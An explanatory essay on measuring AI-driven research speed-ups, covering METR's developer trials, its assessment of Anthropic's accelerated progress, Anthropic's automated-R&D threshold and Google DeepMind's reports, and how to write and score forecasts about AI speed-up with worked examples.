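Randomized trials are the best way to find out whether AI causes a speed-up. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes one run for METR with 16 experienced programmers. They completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude models.

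The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had shortened them by 20%.

Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI today. The developers' mistake about their own speed is more relevant, because much of the later evidence also depends on people's estimates of how much AI helps them.

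METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. It published the results, which cover more than 800 tasks, in February (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 |
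| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero effect. METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

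A trial can miss a large speed-up if developers withhold a few tasks from it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Three would take 20 hours each by hand or two hours each with AI, and the other seven would take five hours each either way. All ten would take 95 hours by hand and 41 with AI, a speed-up of 2.3 times. If the developer submits only the seven that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no speed-up.

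It has also become hard to measure how long each task takes, because developers who use AI agents often work on something else while an agent runs. METR has considered paying more for short, intensive trials, giving everyone the same fixed tasks, or assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI. The last option would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but it would deter even more of those who rely on AI from taking part.

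### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much finished code per day to the shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argued that this implies coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's total output, but others at METR disagree.

The argument relies on standard economic models of how people divide their time. In one simple model, researchers keep spending the same share of their time on code, and their total output is multiplied by the factor increase in code, raised to the power of that share. If they spend half their time on code, eight times as much code gives 8^0.5, or 2.8 times the output. If they spend 30%, it gives 1.9 times.

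Kwa assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. That is doubtful, because people use code differently when it is easier to produce. A commenter on Kwa's note suggested that a company might test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before. The extra code would then save some effort without producing eight times as many successes.

Amdahl's law gives a stricter estimate because it assumes that the project needs the same work as before. Suppose coding takes 30% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster:

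S = 1 / (0.7 + 0.3/10) = 1.37

The project becomes 1.37 times as fast, and even instant coding would make it only 1.43 times as fast. To make the project four times as fast, AI would have to speed up more than 75% of the work. Making it ten times as fast would require speeding up more than 90%, including planning experiments, reading results and deciding what to do next.

### What employees report

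Companies can also ask their employees how much AI helps with the whole job. Anthropic's staff informally report that its internal models make them about 12 times as productive, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a precise definition of a fourfold productivity gain, in response to an earlier claim about Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Under this definition, Anthropic would be equally happy if AI disappeared and its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour. That work includes meetings and thinking, so writing code four times faster would not be enough. The essay called a gain that large very unlikely at the time.

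METR also doubts such surveys. It reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had cited in its February risk report and concluded that the survey was weak evidence about the overall level of risk (METR, 2026). The sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

Surveys are more useful for tracking change, if people's errors stay about the same. In METR's survey of technology workers, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong developers had been in the first trial.

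### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic measured the progress of the models themselves. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about 15 interviews with staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave the team internal data on training, computing power and staff numbers, test scores for unreleased models, and its own forecasts and estimates of AI's effect. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

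Anthropic invited METR to do the work. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though the companies let it use their models for free.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many test scores into one number. METR estimates that Anthropic's score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR rounds its overall estimate to 2 but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

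The ratio depends on how the index combines the tests, because an index point has no natural size. The ratio drops to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models, and Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

A single large jump can also look like a faster trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that if you look only at the models Anthropic has released, you can argue that Mythos caused a one-off jump and that progress then continued at the old rate. The scores of unreleased models count against that explanation. But dprkay's *Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, redraws METR's graph with both a jump at Mythos and a steeper slope afterwards, and this version fits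 the data quite well with a slope only 1.63 times the old one. The distinction between a jump and a steeper slope matters for forecasts because only the slope could continue.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It thinks that other factors probably played a larger part than AI when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI has since become the main reason it continues.

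The timing alone can't show that AI was responsible, because AI progress has accelerated for other reasons before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight lines and accelerating curves to four measures of AI ability, then tested how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to models that write out their reasoning.

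METR's reasons for attributing most of the recent gain to AI are not public. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, so that confidential information wouldn't help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't check its finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

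Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's surprise is one reason to take the assessment seriously, since the team is less likely to have simply found what it was looking for. But it doesn't make up for the missing evidence, especially on the cause.

### What a doubled pace would require

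Doubling a company's progress takes much more than doubling its researchers' productivity. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates the gain in research labour needed to produce the doubled pace.

Researchers mainly improve software, while progress also comes from using more computing power to train models. Let m be the yearly growth from better software and c the yearly growth from training compute, both in logarithms. To double the total without any change in c, software growth has to rise from m to 2m + c:

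Increase in software progress = (2m + c) / m = 2 + c/m

Software progress has to become three times as fast if software and compute used to contribute equally, or 2.5 times as fast if software contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

Software progress also depends on experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and can partly replace each other, as in the ρ = 0 case of the constant-elasticity formula, the pace grows with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps ten times.

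Ten times the labour here means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because research can only be divided among people to a limited extent.

Cotra notes that the result is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff report. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because small changes in the assumptions change the result a lot. If the overall pace rose only 1.4-fold, as in METR's analysis of all developers, the same method gives a gain in labour of about 2.6- to 3.2-fold before the adjustment for easy ideas. The required gain is larger if experiments are harder to replace. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, making software progress two to three times as fast takes about 5 to 22 times as much labour.

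### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has greatly accelerated AI research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company can meet it in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would at the baseline rate. For the second, it must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

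In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version of its report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97.

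METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from its models at that date was low. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that it had not crossed the threshold. The estimate was 1.97, so a tiny change in the analysis could put Anthropic on either side of the threshold, although the speed-up would be practically the same.

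On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing was about the company's expected rate of progress, while the earlier statement was about a single model.

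Using expectations makes sense for a safety rule because a model's test scores reflect past research, so a company that waits for them may find out about an acceleration months late. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that this had happened to it before. But the statement adds little to METR's estimate as evidence of how much AI has sped up research so far. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects, or when, and the forecasts that METR saw are redacted.

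### Google DeepMind's steady progress

Google DeepMind's report from October appears to contradict all this. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but the lab's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the AI or contribute to the work. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the lab attributed this to more computing power and greater investment by the organisation.

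A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

The lab's code figures are consistent with a small speed-up. Suppose coding takes 30% of a project, AI does 12% of the coding without any human time, and the other 88% takes people as long as before. The project becomes only 1.04 times faster. If AI also halves the human time on the other 88%, the project becomes 1.2 times faster. AI could write nearly every line in both cases, because the share of code it writes doesn't measure how long people spend directing and checking it.

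Kavukcuoglu's remark and the steady index could both be right if they use different baselines. The index compares the lab's progress with its past progress, whereas AI's contribution depends on what would have happened without it. As the easy ideas run out, a lab needs more research effort each year to keep the same pace. Suppose it needs twice as much as the year before, but its human staff has grown by only 25%. If AI makes the staff 1.6 times as productive, research effort doubles (1.25 × 1.6 = 2) and the pace stays the same. Without AI, the pace would have fallen to about 63% of the previous year's. AI would then account for more than a third of the year's progress, even though the index would show no acceleration.

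Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing a different result. The headline is about faster releases, and a company can release models more often without improving them more each year by making each improvement smaller. He also spoke a month after the lab published its report, although a month is a short time for a trend to change.

### Comparing the two companies

Computing power makes the two companies' results hard to compare. Google DeepMind attributes Argon's result to more compute, which can raise scores even if AI does none of the research. At Anthropic, METR ruled out faster growth in compute as the explanation, and Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the company's recent gains. If Google DeepMind gets more of its progress from compute than Anthropic does, the same improvement in researchers' productivity would speed up its overall progress less. For example, suppose AI doubles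 the pace of software progress at two companies. If software accounted for 80% of the first company's earlier progress and 40% of the second's, the first would now progress 1.8 times as fast as before and the second 1.4 times.

The two indexes may also measure different abilities. METR's finding applies to tasks with clear answers, where AI has improved quickly. Lorica cautions that it is unclear how well the result carries over to more complex work. An index that gives more weight to hard-to-score work could rise steadily while AECI accelerates.

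AI may also have sped up Anthropic more than Google DeepMind, perhaps because Anthropic is better at using AI for research or because its researchers had access to stronger internal models. An outside assessment of Google DeepMind using the same index and baseline years would show whether this is true.

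## How should a claim about AI speed-up be written and scored?

A claim about AI speed-up should state what will happen, by when and how likely it is, so that people can later score it. Past AI forecasts have been badly wrong in both directions. Forecasters have often underestimated how capable AI would become, especially in mathematics, and some have expected it to change jobs and politics much sooner than it did.

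### Too slow and too fast

In 1997, after a computer beat the world chess champion, the astrophysicist and Go player Piet Hut told The New York Times that computers might need a hundred years or longer to beat people at Go. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 19 years later.

Also in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this prediction as missed. Programs learned to read some kinds of scan as well as doctors, but hospitals kept training and hiring radiologists, who also advise other doctors and carry out procedures. Bengio and colleagues report that medical AI that matches doctors in research often needs another three to five years for approval,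 training and integration into hospital work.

The Ledger tracks the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five and marked four of them as missed, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Loud predictions are a poor sample of forecasts, so the 20% success rate is weak evidence of how accurate more careful forecasters are.

Tournaments are better evidence because all participants give probabilities for the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores a 2022 tournament of 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on earlier questions. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, and the experts had given it 8.6%.

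Professional AI researchers were no better at forecasting progress in mathematics. VentureBeat reports that in a 2023 survey they expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, whose median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution less than two years after that survey. Todd, who had expected fast progress, had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

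The errors continued into this year. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts and superforecasters predicted the length of software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Their medians were 3.4 and 3.5 hours. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

The same forecast of AI progress can be too fast on one measure and too slow on another. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a scenario in which AI very rapidly takes over AI research. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the quantities the scenario predicted had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised that estimate to about 75%. Yet in November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's assessment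 of Anthropic that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

### Abilities and effects

Epoch AI scored 421 people's forecasts of what would happen by the end of 2025. The organisers had recruited the forecasters mainly through posts on X and a monthly AI newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
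|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted AI's abilities fairly well but its effects less well, overestimating some effects and underestimating others. An old baseline explains part of the revenue error. The survey listed current revenue as $4.7 billion, which included an out-of-date figure for OpenAI, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple. Even tripling the correct baseline would have given $19.2 billion, which was far too low because revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

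Revenue can grow as soon as customers choose to pay, but many other effects also depend on voters, employers or regulators. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a well-known 2021 forecast of the world in 2026. The forecast correctly predicted chatbots, agents and the size of training runs, but wrongly predicted a flood of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

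A forecaster can handle the two kinds of claim separately by asking what an effect needs besides the ability. Dan Mayland does this for self-driving taxis in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Self-driving taxis provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024, and Mayland assumed the share would double each year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027. Neither forecast can be scored yet, but Mayland suspects that the experts gave too little weight to regulation and to the work of expanding from city to city.

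### The Brier score

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

Here p is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The square makes honesty the best policy. If the event's true chance is q, the average score works out as:

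Expected score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the second term, which comes from chance. The first term is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating or hedging worsens the expected score.

In the 2022 tournament, the forecasters' probabilities for four results that AI went on to achieve were:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
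| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average Brier score, treating each as a yes-or-no question | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Both groups would have scored much better on these four questions by answering 50% every time. But across all 38 questions with known answers, they were almost equally accurate, because most of the questions concerned other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. For the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

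An average Brier score hides such a pattern because squaring removes the direction of each error and averaging mixes the fields. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 100 claims. Nine of the 90 claims about medicine and weather come true, as do eight of the 10 about mathematics. The overall score is 0.146, which looks respectable, but the score is 0.09 for medicine and weather and 0.65 for mathematics, where the forecasts were far too low.

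Scoring each field separately reveals the problem. Comparing the average probability in a field with the share of claims that came true, here 10% and 80%, also shows the direction of the error. The claims have to be chosen in advance, because anyone who picks only the surprising results, like the four in the table, can make almost any forecaster look biased.

A score also needs a baseline. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow changes. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. Anyone who writes a claim can now get a good second forecast cheaply from an AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters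 on ForecastBench* found that the best AI systems were probably about as accurate as the median forecast of a group of superforecasters.

### What counts as "solved"?

A question's wording can affect a forecast's score more than the forecaster's view of AI does. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The median estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

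Mayland noticed that a problem counted as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, said so. The institute waits at least two years after a solution is published and requires general acceptance among mathematicians. Mayland therefore answered 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030.

OpenAI published its solution in September 2026, so the two years can't end before September 2028. The answer for 2027 will almost certainly be "no". Mayland would then score 0.0004. Someone who had answered 90%, rightly expecting AI to solve such a problem in time, would score 0.81. It would have been fairer to both to ask separately when a proof checker will accept an AI's solution and when the institute will recognise it.

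A forecasting question can also become impossible to score, or be scored on incomplete results. One question in the survey that Epoch AI scored was whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion. OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, so nobody could score those forecasts. Another question used a test of seven machine-learning tasks, and the final result came from a model that had attempted only five.

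### A procedure in eight steps

A complete claim has a task class, a measure, a baseline, a size, a date and a probability. To fill these in, a forecaster can work through eight steps:

1. Name the task class and the measure, including who will take the measurement and what to do if they stop.
2. List the steps of the present method and each step's share of the time.
3. Find the checking cost, which is the time and money needed to find out whether a proposed answer is right.
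4. Find the nearest scaling trend.
5. Identify the serial floor, the time taken by steps that must follow one another and that AI can't shorten.
6. Ask whether AI could remove a step altogether.
7. State a range for the speed-up factor, or for another measure if speed is the wrong one, and a probability.
8. Name the observation that would prove the claim wrong.

The trend should be measured in a suitable unit. Todd admits misjudging how test scores rise by treating an increase from 2% to 4% more like one from 10% to 12%. On a logarithmic curve, going from 2% to 4% is as big an increase as going from 10% to 20%. For the last step, Mayland recommends a "pre-mortem", which means imagining that the forecast has failed and asking why.

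The three examples below use the procedure. Their probabilities are illustrative, as are any times and shares without a named source.

### Formal proofs of published theorems

The task is to translate a published proof into one that a proof checker accepts. A panel of mathematicians could measure how long this takes by drawing 50 theorems at random from a few journals and recording the median working hours per theorem, from first reading to accepted proof.

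Suppose the 2025 baseline is 200 hours. People spend 180 of them writing the formal proof and 20 making sure that the formal statement means the same as the published one. The proof takes almost no effort to check, but the statement takes more, because a proof checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem and a person has to catch the error.

The closest trend is METR's time horizons. The best models can finish tasks that take a person about one working week, or 40 hours. If that length doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 200 hours in a little over eight months. AI will probably reach 200 hours sooner on formal proofs, because it has already written computer-checked proofs of several famous results.

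If AI writes the proof in four hours and people still need 20 to compare the statements, the job takes 24 hours, which is 8.3 times faster. If AI also halves the comparison time, the job takes 14 hours, or 14 times faster. Even if AI wrote proofs instantly, these factors would rise only to 10 and 20, so the forecast depends mostly on how long the comparison takes. AI might also remove the translation step if mathematicians begin to publish formal proofs with their papers. The panel should leave such papers out of the sample.

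The finished claim could be that there is a 70% chance the median time will be at most a tenth of the 2025 baseline by the end of 2027, with an 80% range of 6 to 40 for the speed-up factor. A median above 20 hours would prove the claim wrong. A proof whose statement doesn't match the published theorem would count as unfinished.

### From drug candidate to approval

Here the task class is new drugs for chronic diseases, and the measure is the median time from choosing a candidate to approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One LEAP panellist put the median time through the approval process at over ten years. The table divides ten years into invented steps.

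| Step | Years now | Years with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests and permission to begin trials | 1.5 | 1 |
| Planning trials, opening hospital sites and recruiting | 3 | 2 |
| Treating patients and following their health | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Analysing and writing up the results | 1 | 0.2 |
| The regulator's review | 1 | 0.7 |
| Total | 10 | 7.4 |

The whole process becomes 1.35 times faster. The 3.5 years with patients are both the checking time and the serial floor. Even if every other step became instant, the process would be only 2.9 times faster. Much stronger drugs or trusted early signs of success could lower that floor.

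A short fixed delay matters more as the rest of a process gets faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that the FDA must announce a meeting of its advisers at least 15 days ahead. They suggest this may help explain why a key meeting on a COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results. Fifteen days is a tiny part of a ten-year process, but it would be a quarter of a two-month one.

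The date also limits how far the median can fall. For the median to fall to five years in 2032, at least half of the drugs the FDA approves that year must have become candidates in 2027 or later. Most of the drugs approved in 2032 are probably already in development, so today's AI can speed up only their remaining steps.

The claim could therefore give a 97% chance that the median for drugs approved in 2032 will exceed five years, with an 80% range of 7.5 to 10.5 years. A median of five years or less would prove it wrong.

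We can learn little from this claim about drugs designed with the AI of 2027. Testing those drugs would require following all the candidates chosen that year. The first approvals would be misleading, because any of those drugs approved by 2032 must have taken about five years or less. A better measure would be the share approved within eight years, although that means waiting until 2035.

LEAP's experts forecast what share of recent drugs' sales will come from AI-discovered drugs. Their median forecasts were 5% for 2030 and 25% for 2040, while the superforecasters expected 45% for 2040. Any of these forecasts could come true without any drug reaching patients sooner.

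### Weather two weeks ahead

In weather forecasting, AI can bring a large gain or almost none, depending on what is measured. Suppose a forecast takes six hours to produce: three to collect and combine measurements, two and a half to run the model, and half an hour to send out the results. An AI model that runs in a minute makes the modelling step 150 times faster and the whole process 1.7 times faster. But someone planning for a day two weeks away wants a more accurate forecast and gains nothing from getting it two and a half hours sooner.

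A suitable measure compares the forecast with the average weather for the date:

Skill = 1 − (squared error of the forecast / squared error of the average)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and one no better than the average has a skill of 0. Checking a forecast is easy, since anyone can wait two weeks and read a thermometer. Developers can check even faster by testing the model on past weather, as long as the model wasn't trained on it.

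The known scaling trends are little help at this range. In its stricter test, the study of NOAA's forecasts found no clear effect of computing power beyond three days, and the steep improvements in AI weather models were for forecasts six hours ahead. Chaos limits how accurate forecasts can be at this range. AI can partly avoid that limit by predicting a week's average temperature or the chance of a heatwave, but those are different tasks and need separate claims.

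A forecaster might give a 90% chance that no public system will forecast daily temperatures 14 days ahead with a skill above 0.25, measured over all of 2028 at 100 weather stations chosen in advance. One system with a skill of 0.3 over the full year would prove the claim wrong, but a single good month wouldn't, because the weather on neighbouring days is too similar to count as 30 separate tests.

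### If AI could do a month of research

Sometimes a forecast depends on an event that hasn't happened yet. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if that event occurs, and it can show what evidence would change people's minds.

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. They asked whether, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would make as much progress as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023. They measured progress in "effective compute", which counts better methods as extra computing power. If a model uses twice the compute and its methods need half as much compute for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

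Tripling the pace is a bigger change than it sounds. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year, it would have grown a million-fold in six years. Fitting that growth into two years would take a thousand-fold increase each year.

| Median probability | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| With no condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI beats human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

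Bengio and colleagues also report the rise to 18%, but it applies only to the superforecasters. The experts hardly moved. To see what that could mean, split a person's overall probability into two parts, where C is the condition:

P(speed-up) = P(speed-up if C) × P(C) + P(speed-up if not C) × (1 − P(C))

Suppose a superforecaster with the median answers gave C a 30% chance. Then 0.08 = 0.18 × 0.3 + x × 0.7, so x, the probability of a speed-up without C, is about 4%. Seeing AI succeed at month-long projects would raise this person's forecast from 8% to 18%, and seeing it fail would halve it. An expert whose forecast stays at about 20% either thinks the condition makes little difference or was already almost sure that AI would meet it. (This is only a guide, because group medians don't have to obey the formula.)

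Other conditions were less useful. Assuming that AI would beat people on day-long machine-learning tasks barely changed the forecasts, since many participants already expected this by 2027. The participating experts thought a tripling more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true, which may happen soon for this one. At METR's current doubling time, models would take seven or eight months to go from finishing one-week tasks to finishing tasks that take a working month. But METR's time horizons are based on a 50% success rate on well-specified tasks, which is easier than beating good researchers on open-ended ones.

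METR's estimate that Anthropic has doubled its pace doesn't settle the main question, because the baselines differ. The pilot study uses 2018 to 2024 as its baseline, and the Anthropic estimate uses March 2024 to October 2025. If progress in that later period was already 1.5 times as fast as before, doubling it would mean three times the older pace. The two studies also measure progress in different units, and the Anthropic estimate covers only one company, not the whole field.

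Superforecasters and experts agreed about research speed but not about its effects. METR and the institute asked them about four extreme events, such as the world's energy use doubling within a year. The superforecasters' median probabilities were all below 0.5%, and the experts' were all above 18%. The gap remained even when the question assumed a tenfold acceleration in AI progress. With only 18 participants, the exact figures are uncertain, but rounding or wording is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

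### When AI changes the method

A list of today's steps can mislead a forecaster if AI replaces the whole method. A careful list of the steps in a 1997 Go program would have supported Hut's forecast, because programs then couldn't search through enough possible moves to play well, and faster computers alone would not have fixed that for a very long time. Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* explains that AlphaGo could search far fewer possibilities because it had learned to recognise good moves from more than 30 million moves by human experts and from thousands of games against itself.

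A claim about AI speed-up should consider what the problem requires of any method, as well as what the present method does. The rules of Go let a computer play a practice game and find out who won almost at once. That was already true in 1997, so a program that could learn from practice had plenty of room to improve. A new way of designing drugs doesn't get such quick feedback, because someone still has to find out what the drug does to patients. Forecasters can use this reasoning to identify where a new method would bring a large gain, but not to predict when it will arrive, just as nobody could have worked out from the rules of Go that the breakthrough would come in 2016.

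The forecaster therefore also has to give a probability that a new method will arrive in time. Suppose a claim has a 5% chance of coming true with the present method and a 60% chance with a new one, and that the chance of a new one by the deadline is 20%:

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16

Allowing for a new method raises the forecast from 5% to 16%. The 20% chance of a new method is a guess, but the forecaster can improve it over time by scoring past claims. If claims like this come true half the time in mathematics and almost never in medicine, the forecaster should expect new methods more often in mathematics and less often in medicine.
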